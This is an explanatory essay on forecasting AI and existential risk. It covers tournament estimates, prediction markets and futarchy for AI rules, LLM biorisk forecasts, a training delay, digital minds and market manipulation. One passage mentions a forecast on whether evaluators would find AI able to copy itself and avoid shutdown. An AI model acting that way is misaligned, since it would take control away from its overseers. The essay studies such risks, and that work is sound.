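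The two groups' priorities differed less than their forecasts. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI deserved less total funding than nuclear risk but was more underfunded.

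The way a question is asked can also change estimates enormously. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") than in percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament less, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

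### Why no one can collect on extinction

A prediction market would do even worse. A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100 would trade near zero whatever traders believed. Someone who puts the chance at 10% has no reason to buy it at any price, because no buyer would be alive to collect, and a seller would keep the money in every case where anyone could use it.

Conditional markets on welfare have the same problem, but it is harder to see because the prices look normal. Suppose policy A has a 20% chance of causing extinction and otherwise yields a welfare score of 0.9, while policy B is safe and yields 0.8. The exchange can pay out on policy A only if people survive, in which case the score is 0.9, so A's contract trades at 0.90. B's trades at 0.80, so a futarchy would choose A. If extinction counts as zero, however, A's expected welfare is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72,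 which is lower than B's 0.80.

Traders who know about the danger can't correct this by betting. Someone who sold A's contract at 0.72 to reflect the danger would lose 0.18 if people survived to settle it. The price would stay at 0.90 even if the chance of extinction were 90%.

Hanson recognises that a betting market's estimates always assume that the market will survive to pay. He might ignore the resulting bias if it is small, to keep the system simple. Otherwise, he would have officials estimate afterwards how likely destruction had been and include that estimate in the welfare measure. The official score would be an average of actual welfare and the welfare assigned to destruction, weighted by the estimated chances of survival and destruction. If the country adopted A and survived, and officials concluded that the risk had been 20%, the contract would pay 0.72. Traders who expected this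 would price it at 0.72, and B would win.

The repair works only if the officials' estimate is accurate, because traders would be forecasting the officials' judgment, as they forecast a jury's in markets on trial verdicts. If traders expect officials to say 5%, they will price A's contract at 0.855 and A will win again. A would lose only if they expected an estimate above about 11%. Nobody can show afterwards which estimate was right, because survival is almost as likely with a 20% risk as with a 5% one (80% against 95%). Officials would also be making their estimate just after the country had survived and prospered under A, and companies that had profited from the policy would want them to say it had never been dangerous.

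Representatives would also have to assign a score to extinction. Some may find zero the natural choice, while people who think that losing all future generations is far worse than ordinary misery might choose −1. Changing the score from zero to −1 would lower the risk above which Policy A loses to B from 11% to about 5%.

Traders who expect AI to transform the economy have other reasons to avoid long-term bets. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* favours using markets to reveal what happens inside AI companies, but asks how they would work if people also expected their property to be taken or interest rates to behave strangely. Even a well-informed forecaster may not bet on events in 2050 if they expect money to be worthless by then.

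### Whether debate or a track record can settle the risk

Officials who asked a panel like the XPT's to estimate extinction risk would get different answers from different members. The XPT gave participants four months to discuss the risks and paid them for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One recalled that their teammates were "mostly anonymous usernames" and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details.

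In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people a better chance to persuade each other. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, wrote and held video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

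The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion accounted for little of the concerned group's small decrease. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%, so that was not their main disagreement. Sceptics started from the observation that the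 world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fate of large animals after humans arrived. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't soon be shown to be wrong. The XPT participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that those participants were wrong about the distant future.

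When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these overall. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records would not have settled the dispute.

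Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year, but AI then solved one.

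This is a good reason to trust experts more than superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but only a modest reason to trust them more on extinction. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained under the same assumption.

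By contrast, superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, put the risk of extinction at 0.088%, and experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. Hadshar notes, however, that superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasting together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

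The institute can check more forecasts in 2030 and others in 2050. One question for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Zhang and colleagues propose paying forecasters sooner by linking forecasts. If a forecast about 2050 influenced a nearer one that came true, the person who made the 2050 forecast would receive part of the reward. Someone would have to decide whether it had influenced the nearer forecast, and a bad forecast about 2050 could still lead to a good one about 2030.

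Hanson's easiest solution for bets about the distant future is to define total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as officials will define it next year. Traders could then settle up every year. For extinction risk, though, each year's payment would depend on the next official estimate, which would depend on the one after that. No estimate in the chain would ever be checked against an actual outcome.

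Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test AI forecasters. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each result follows. A forecaster that did well would have shown some skill at estimating the effects of decisions, which researchers can never observe so clearly in the real world. But Freeciv's rules are fixed and its designers know them, whereas much of the dispute over AI concerns what a new kind of system would be able to do.

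### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Forecasters may do better with a risk that is closer and more specific. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

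*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that some models already had some of those capabilities. The experts forecast that the risk would fall almost back to its original level if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and developers added safeguards to their models.

At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher, because 100,000 is the minimum in the question. If a typical epidemic of this kind killed ten million people, the increase would amount to 120,000 expected deaths a year. A government weighing the safeguards would need a forecast of the expected deaths, and another of how much useful research the safeguards would prevent. It would then have to decide how to compare people who might die in an epidemic with patients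 who might die waiting for a treatment. The forecasts suggest that safeguards would probably reduce the risk, but they don't settle how much of a slowdown in research is worth accepting.

Some direct evidence comes from a later randomised trial by a group called Active Site, which tested whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute had people forecast the results, and its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted them more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. They thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful.

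Their estimates also moved much closer together, unlike those in the debates about extinction. The new data may have persuaded them, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved toward the group for that reason.

Policy analysts already use forecasts of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which examines whether faster science is worth the added danger, treats the XPT's figures as "the gold standard" for biological catastrophe. They may well be the best available, but that label makes it easy to forget that nobody has been able to check the long-run forecasts.

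### Expert panels and the European code

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May 2026 round. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter about as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates, superforecasters by more.

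The panel also asked about the overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, since a technology as important as agriculture could still make life worse. Among experts, 57.5% predicted a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. These figures are hard to use because two people who expect the same new medicines, job losses and decline in friendships might give opposite answers if they care about those things differently. Two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so many of the optimistic experts must have thought that other benefits would outweigh this.

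The panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence is a forecast of the panel's own opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Readers can easily miss that such questions are about opinion. Someone who is sure that AI will progress slowly might still expect 20% of panelists to call its progress rapid, and readers could mistake that 20% for the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report because of this confusion, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

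The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes developers' own forecasts in safety planning. Developers of the most capable models estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. An early warning gives a company time to prepare safeguards. But even with a perfect forecast of the date, the company that wants to release the model would still define the tiers and make the most important judgment, which is how much risk to accept in each.

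### What a delay of two to three days leaves open

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

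Using its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, but its other research continues.

Lifland compares this with a different measure, a waiting period before a company may use each new model to help develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation,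 the first would come about two months later and the second about three and a half to five months later.

These estimates are useful for choosing between ways to slow AI down. They show that a long pause in one activity may cause little delay if everything else continues. But delay was not Anthropic's main purpose, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't include the benefit of better security. A thief who steals a model can use it without any of the developer's safeguards, and six weeks of work on security may make such a theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

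A forecast also can't show whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a three-day delay holds back medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a day, so 3,000 lives are lost. Suppose the extra security also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves 10,000 lives on average. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if one compares only the expected number of lives saved. Someone who thinks that patients alive today have a stronger claim to help could accept every figure and still reject the delay.

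Amodei and Lifland could agree on the two to three days and still want different policies. Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the technology has great benefits. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if that fails. Part of this disagreement is about facts. Lifland and colleagues think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary. Forecasters could estimate how likely such a deal is, or how far behind the Chinese companies are, but not how much extra risk of extinction would be worth accepting to keep an authoritarian government from building AI first.

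### Whether AI systems will have minds

All these forecasts count only harm to humans. A disaster that left 4,000 people alive alongside a billion contented AI systems would count as extinction in the XPT, whether or not the systems' lives had any value. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The researchers noted that not every participant would consider this change bad. Whether it would be bad depends partly on whether the AI systems have experiences that matter.

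In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in fields such as philosophy, AI and forecasting about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible, 20% that someone will create one by 2030, and 65% that someone will do so by 2100. Many experts expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to grow quickly after the first one is created.

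No event in 2030 will show whether the 20% forecast was good. By then an AI system may talk convincingly about its feelings, but it could have learned to do so from human writing. Forecasters could instead predict observable things, such as whether a system will have long-term memory and pursue its own goals, or whether most neuroscientists will call it conscious. But whether those outcomes are evidence of experience depends on a theory of consciousness, and the experts may have reached their 20% using very different theories.

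The survey's sample also matters more than it would for an ordinary forecast, such as one about an election, because no result will eventually expose a biased sample. People who think the whole idea of digital minds is confused are less likely to study them or to answer a long survey about them.

Caviola and Saad also asked how society would respond to digital minds, and whether the overall welfare of those minds would be positive or negative. Society's response is human behaviour, so people will be able to check forecasts of it. Forecasting overall welfare also requires some way to add up the welfare of very different minds. Suppose a company runs 900,000 copies of a system that are mildly content and 100,000 that suffer badly. If mild contentment counts as +1 and bad suffering as −5, the total is +400,000. If the suffering counts as −10, the total is −100,000. Two experts who agreed about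 what the systems would feel could therefore give opposite forecasts by weighing suffering differently.

A regulator who accepted the 20% figure would still have to decide how to act on a one-in-five chance of sentience. One approach is to give an AI system's interests a fifth of the weight they would get if it were certainly sentient. Another is to ignore those interests until sentience is more likely than not, since protecting systems that feel nothing could deprive people of useful treatments and work. A third is to treat any substantial chance as enough to forbid cruelty, because avoiding it often requires little sacrifice. If the estimate rose from 20% to 40%, the weight on AI welfare would double under the first approach. Nothing would change under the other two, because sentience would still be less likely than not and the ban on cruelty would already be in force.

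## Evidence on manipulation, insiders and wealthy traders

If a government chose its AI policy by market prices, a developer that stood to lose from an approval rule could try to block the rule by trading. Hanson thinks such attempts would do little harm and might help. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he predicts that a real-money market will become more accurate as traders learn that more rich groups want to manipulate it.

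### How a manipulator can attract better information

Hanson and Oprea made this argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), which adapts a standard model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, one trader knows something about a contract's value and others trade for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the total of their orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the value. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who wants the price close to some target.

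Suppose everyone expects a developer to sell 10,000 contracts to push a price down. The dealer treats 10,000 sales as uninformative, so they don't move the price. If the developer sells 15,000, the price is too low, and if it sells 5,000, the price is too high. These errors cancel on average, so the target that traders expect the manipulator to have doesn't affect the average price.

The manipulator's unpredictability also makes information more valuable. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's expected profit is half the product of two standard deviations, that of the contract's value and that of the uninformed orders. If the first is 10 cents and the second is 1,000 contracts, the expected profit is $50. A manipulator who doubles the standard deviation of uninformed orders raises it to $100. The informed trader also doubles their own orders, so the price reflects as much of their information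 as before. Someone who would have to spend $75 on research now has a reason to do it, and their trades make the price more accurate.

This assumes that other traders have enough money to take the other side of the manipulator's bets and are right on average about what the manipulator wants. If they didn't realise that a developer had a stake in the rule, they would mistake its sales for bad news about the rule, and the errors would all go in the same direction. Even if errors cancel over many decisions, a legislature that votes on an approval rule once may still be misled by the error in that one case.

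Hanson argues that a market that decides important policies can't stay small. If groups on both sides have similar funds, their trades will enlarge the market. If one side is richer, speculators who know this can profit by betting against that side.

### Early tests at racetracks, in laboratories and on elections

In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer published a test of manipulation at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much people have bet on each horse. He placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. Since Camerer took his money back, the odds could have stayed distorted only if other bettors had copied him.

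Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. They gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price, and so a reason to push prices up. According to Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), the other traders allowed for this incentive and the manipulation failed.

A related experiment by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added outside observers who forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders earned more if observers forecast a particular value. These traders tried to move prices to produce that forecast, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

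Both experiments made manipulation fairly unattractive, because manipulators bore their own trading losses and each could leave the loss-making trades to the others.

Rhode and Strumpf studied about a century of betting on US elections, including attempts by politicians to improve their odds by betting on themselves. They also made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved at first in almost every case but soon returned close to their earlier levels. Rasooly and Rozzi object that the historical cases can't show where prices would have gone without the manipulation. The experiment avoids that problem, but 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect.

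### When manipulation works

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. In each of 20 three-minute rounds, eight traders bought and sold an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, a market that combined them perfectly would price the asset at about 94.

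Sixteen of the rounds included a manipulator who knew the true value and had a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly 30 forecasters watching the market invested, not on trading profits. Deck and colleagues compare the manipulator to a terrorist who wants officials to defend the wrong target.

The correlation between average prices and perfect prices was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, but 0.02 in the session with them. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and inexperienced ones tended to invest in the wrong outcome. The manipulators misled people and still made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds.

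This is strong evidence that manipulation can work, but weaker evidence about how often it will. The researchers ran only one session of each type, with eight ordinary traders. Even without manipulators, prices were quite inaccurate and often too high.

The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, so the balance of unfilled offers still contained useful information. The most successful forecasters used it. A regulator could do the same, though a manipulator who expected this could also place misleading offers.

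Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on a much larger scale, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. The questions covered politics, wars, sport and AI. The researchers randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone, and they placed bets to move the prices. This created an average gap of about ten points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days, and after 60 days it was 5.6, still more than half its original size.

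These markets were small. They had an average of 27 traders before the researchers' bets, and the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Distortions faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, prices had gone a third of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% of the way in the others. Prices had gone almost halfway back in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, probably because traders could check the price against another estimate.

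A follow-up with 110 real-money markets, where the average bet cost about $16, found a similar pattern over six days. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a distortion of the same size could last even longer in a very large market, though nobody has tested this. They think it would cost more to reverse, and that traders would be more likely to believe that whoever paid for it was well informed.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, January 2026) simulates an election betting market to study what happens when one bettor is much richer than the rest. The bettors have different budgets and skills, and receive noisy information about public opinion. In the simulation, a rich bettor with a mistaken belief temporarily shifts the price in proportion to the bettor's share of the money multiplied by the size of the mistake. The distortion lasts longer if the other bettors learn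 slowly or follow the market price.

The simulated market recovers because bettors keep receiving new information about the true state of opinion. Traders betting on how a country would fare under an approval rule might not get comparably good information for years.

That difference helps explain the conflicting results. Racetrack bettors had seen many races and would know the winner within minutes, so they had little reason to let a strange bet change their minds. Traders on Manifold often had no other estimate to go by. In the 2006 experiment, traders also knew the direction in which the manipulators wanted to push the price, whereas in Deck and colleagues' experiment that direction changed from round to round.

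A market on an AI rule would have features of both. Traders would know that most developers oppose the rule, which supports Hanson's argument. But as on Manifold, they would wait a long time for the outcome and have few independent estimates of it. They would also trade against people who cared more about the decision than about their bets.

### What it would cost to block an AI rule

Suppose welfare contracts are worth 64 cents if the government adopts the approval rule and 60 cents if it does not. A developer that wants to stop the rule offers to sell contracts in the first market at 59 cents and keeps selling until trading ends. Other traders see a bargain and buy 20 million contracts for $11.8 million.

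If the price stays at 59 cents, the government rejects the rule and the exchange cancels every trade in that market. The developer gets back the $8.2 million it had to set aside to cover its bets and loses only the interest, about $34,000 for a month at 5% a year. If other traders outbid the developer and the rule passes, the developer loses five cents per contract on average, or $1 million.

Suppose the rule would cost the developer $500 million. If trying to manipulate the market has an even chance of success, it is worthwhile unless the other traders would buy about 10 billion contracts, for $5.9 billion. By comparison, MetaDAO's vote on a $6 million token sale attracted less than $900,000 in trades, and Asterisk found only $25 million in trading across all the markets on AI progress.

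A national decision market would presumably attract much more money than that, as Hanson expects. Traders who opposed the developer would also get a refund if they lost, so they would risk little. But they would earn nothing unless they jointly outbid the developer, and each would have to trust the others to keep buying. The benefits of the rule would also be spread over millions of people, few of whom would gain enough to spend money defending it.

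### Trading on inside knowledge

People can also profit from private information without wanting to influence anything. In July 2026, *Officials probe whether White House teleprompter operator profited off Trump's words* (Allyn, 2026) reported the first known investigation of suspected insider trading on a prediction market by someone inside the White House. The teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, had seen President Trump's speeches in advance and bet on them on Kalshi. He made more than $107,500, according to *Trump teleprompter operator ordered to pay nearly $173K over Kalshi bets* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

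Perez settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, in August. Fortune's *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000* (2026) reports that he had to give up his profits, pay a $65,000 fine and stop trading for three years.

Insider trades usually make prices more accurate, but the insider's profit comes from other traders, who may respond by trading less. Suppose a contract on the release of an AI model by March is worth 60 cents on public information. If one seller in ten is an employee who knows that the company has postponed the release past March, a contract bought from a random seller is worth only 0.9 × 60 = 54 cents. Ordinary buyers will offer less or leave, which makes the market smaller and easier to manipulate.

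AI developers' staff know the most about dangerous capabilities, unpublished test results and release plans, so a market on an approval rule would need their information. Letting them trade would allow them to profit from confidential information at other people's expense, but banning them would leave much of the most important information out of the price.

Staff who can bet on a danger may keep quiet about it. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model can break into hospital networks, and a contract on whether testers will find such a capability costs 20 cents. The engineer can make more money by buying contracts before telling anyone. Hanson replies that people who have placed all the bets they can will want to reveal what they know, because the price will then move in their favour, though he concedes that there may be a problem if people never think they have finished betting. His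 reply is plausible, but even a week's delay could matter if the company is about to release the model.

### Changing the outcome

A trader who can influence an event doesn't need to predict it. They can warm the thermometer that one contract depends on, or threaten the journalist whose report settles another. Perez only read the speeches, but a speechwriter could have added a word to make a bet pay off.

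An AI company controls many of the events people might bet on. Suppose a contract on the release of a model by June 30 trades at 90 cents. An executive could sell 100,000 contracts, delay the release until July 1 and make $90,000. Other traders would lose money, and a regulator who relied on the price would be unprepared for the delay.

Hanson doubts that people would do serious damage to win bets, because few can harm a whole company or country and there are easier crimes. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002, Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's share price fell, then sabotaged about a thousand of its computers. He caused $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall, and investigators soon caught him.

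Hanson adds that a saboteur could not change a choice between two policies just by harming the country. Traders would have to expect the harm under one policy but not the other, so the saboteur would have to commit beforehand to causing it under only one, and either convince other traders or have a lot of money to bet.

This is reassuring if the market measures national welfare, but less so if it uses a narrower measure that an AI regulator could choose, such as the number of reported incidents. Developers who opposed an approval rule could make it known that they would report every minor fault if it passed and only serious ones if it didn't. Traders would then expect more reported incidents with the rule than without it, and would trade accordingly. The developers wouldn't need to trade, break the law or cause any incidents.

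### Proposals designed to pass

People can also exploit a decision market by writing a proposal that raises the price but benefits only themselves. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the forum Ethereum Research, describes five ways to do this in organisations like MetaDAO. In its examples, a proposal passes if the organisation's token trades at least 2% higher in the pass market than in the fail market.

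The simplest form of manipulation is to buy approval. Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work that would reduce the token's value from $1.00 to $0.98. To get the proposal through, the consultant must keep the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by four cents per token. If other people sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000 on the trades but still comes out $600,000 ahead. The scheme is profitable unless they sell at least 25 million. Many holders won't sell even if they dislike the proposal, because they want to keep their tokens.

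In a more subtle version, a developer does the work only as a fallback. The developer asks for $300,000 for a project that would cost $180,000 to complete, and buys pass tokens to support the price. If few people sell, the developer skips the work and loses $120,000 on the tokens, which is less than the $180,000 the work would cost. If many people sell, the developer completes the project, and the tokens are worth what they cost. A contract that requires the developer to do the work would prevent this.

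Vague proposals discourage people from betting against them. In the post's example, a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposal with secret terms is bad. Selling tokens would make the sceptic $26,000 if the proposal is bad, but lose $60,000 if it is good. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't trade. AI bills often leave important terms, such as what counts as an adequate safety test, for a regulator to decide later. Traders would hesitate to bet against such a bill for the same reason.

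A proposer can also exploit the selection bias in conditional prices by proposing something just before important news about it arrives. In the post's example, a $600,000 advertising campaign is worthwhile only if a large exchange joins, which has a 20% chance. The campaign loses $280,000 on average, but the proposal is most likely to pass if the exchange joins, so the pass price can be high enough to approve it. The post includes the caveat that its figures overstate the effect, since the proposal would sometimes pass without the exchange.

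The last method is to make a threat. Suppose a company asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and says it will withdraw its services if refused. The threat lowers the fail price, so even an overpriced grant looks better than refusal. That comparison is correct, but the company might not have made the threat if the organisation were known never to give in.

AI companies could make similar threats openly and legally. Suppose a developer says it will stop offering its models in the country if the approval rule passes. Its withdrawal would lower welfare by 0.05, so the rule's lead of 0.04 disappears if traders think the developer is more than 80% likely to follow through. If several developers made the same threat, a lower probability would be enough. A legislature can pass the bill despite the threat or change it, but futarchy's basic rule would reject the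 bill as long as traders believed the threat.

A reader of the post thought the danger was more theoretical than practical, because approving one bad proposal would show that others could pass. The reader gave the example of a request that Kleros hire a developer at an inflated rate. Hiring the developer might have cost 1% or 2% of the organisation's value, but the reader would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the request had passed. The reply was that many holders would still prefer to keep their tokens, and that a large enough threat could outweigh the fear of future ones. The reader's defence relies partly on treating approval as bad news about the organisation, so randomising decisions to fix the selection bias would remove much of that protection.

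The post concludes that someone has to review proposals before trading starts and reject those with vague terms, threats or unenforceable promises. But reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block better ones. A market for AI laws would therefore still depend on the people who control the agenda, and a company that couldn't manipulate the price could lobby them instead.

### Whether the rich lose influence unless they are informed

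In 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that under Hanson's plan "one wild-eyed millionaire could blow the whole system". Hanson (2000) replied that we should ask how much harm the millionaire could do under other institutions. He also argued that no trader is rich enough to dominate a speculative market if most other traders think that trader is wrong.

In his paper on futarchy, Hanson adds that rich people who bet without better information will lose money, and with it their influence. He also suggests that a government could limit how much each person may bet. It is fair to compare prediction markets with other institutions, which companies already spend money to influence through lobbying and advertising. A trader may lose money by mispricing a contract, whereas misleading a legislator doesn't usually cost a lobbyist anything.

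The claim that losses will reduce uninformed traders' influence is weaker when traders have something else to gain. If a developer loses $10 million on bets to avoid a rule that would cost it $500 million, it ends up richer than if it had not bet. Even if the bets brought no other benefit, a company worth $50 billion that lost $10 million a year would still have about 99% of its wealth after 50 years. If manipulation succeeds in blocking a rule, the company's bets are refunded and it loses almost nothing.

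Hanson also considers what would happen if Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, tried to move a price. Other traders would probably let him move it somewhat, because they would suspect he knew something. An AI developer has the same advantage, because it does know more about its models than almost anyone else. If it bets heavily against an approval rule, traders can't easily tell whether it has evidence that the rule would do harm or wants to avoid the cost.

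Large bets in practice have been just as hard to interpret. Smart and colleagues recount that in 2024 Polymarket identified a French trader who had bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may have been well informed, but people who saw the price move before the election could not be sure.

Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on individual trades or budgets. These would make manipulation harder if exchanges could stop people from using several accounts. But they would also restrict the traders who correct a distorted price, as PredictIt's limits did. A rule that applied only to companies with a stake in the decision would avoid this problem, but it would exclude much of what those companies know.

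### When a price changes what it predicts

A manipulator can sometimes make a false price come at least partly true. Suppose donors and politicians put more effort into an approval law when it seems likely to pass, so that its chance of passing is 10% plus half the market price. At 20 cents, the price is accurate. If a supporter keeps buying until the price reaches 40 cents, the law's chance rises to 30%. The supporter then overpays by 10 cents for each contract bought at 40 cents, rather than the 20 cents it would have been if the law's chance had stayed at 20%.

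*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that public prices can coordinate behaviour. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate, but each may hesitate to act without knowing what the others think. A price gives them all the same number to react to. After Joe Biden's debate with Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko thinks the market became part of the information Democrats used to judge whether Biden could continue, but does not claim that it caused their panic.

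Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when a price is widely seen and people trust it and need to predict what others will do. A change in price should also matter more if it lasts, most traders bet in the same direction, and no small group caused it. He combines these three features into an index. The index is high for the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, when his price rose by about 11 cents and stayed there for at least four hours, and low for the debate, when a similar rise had mostly disappeared within four hours.

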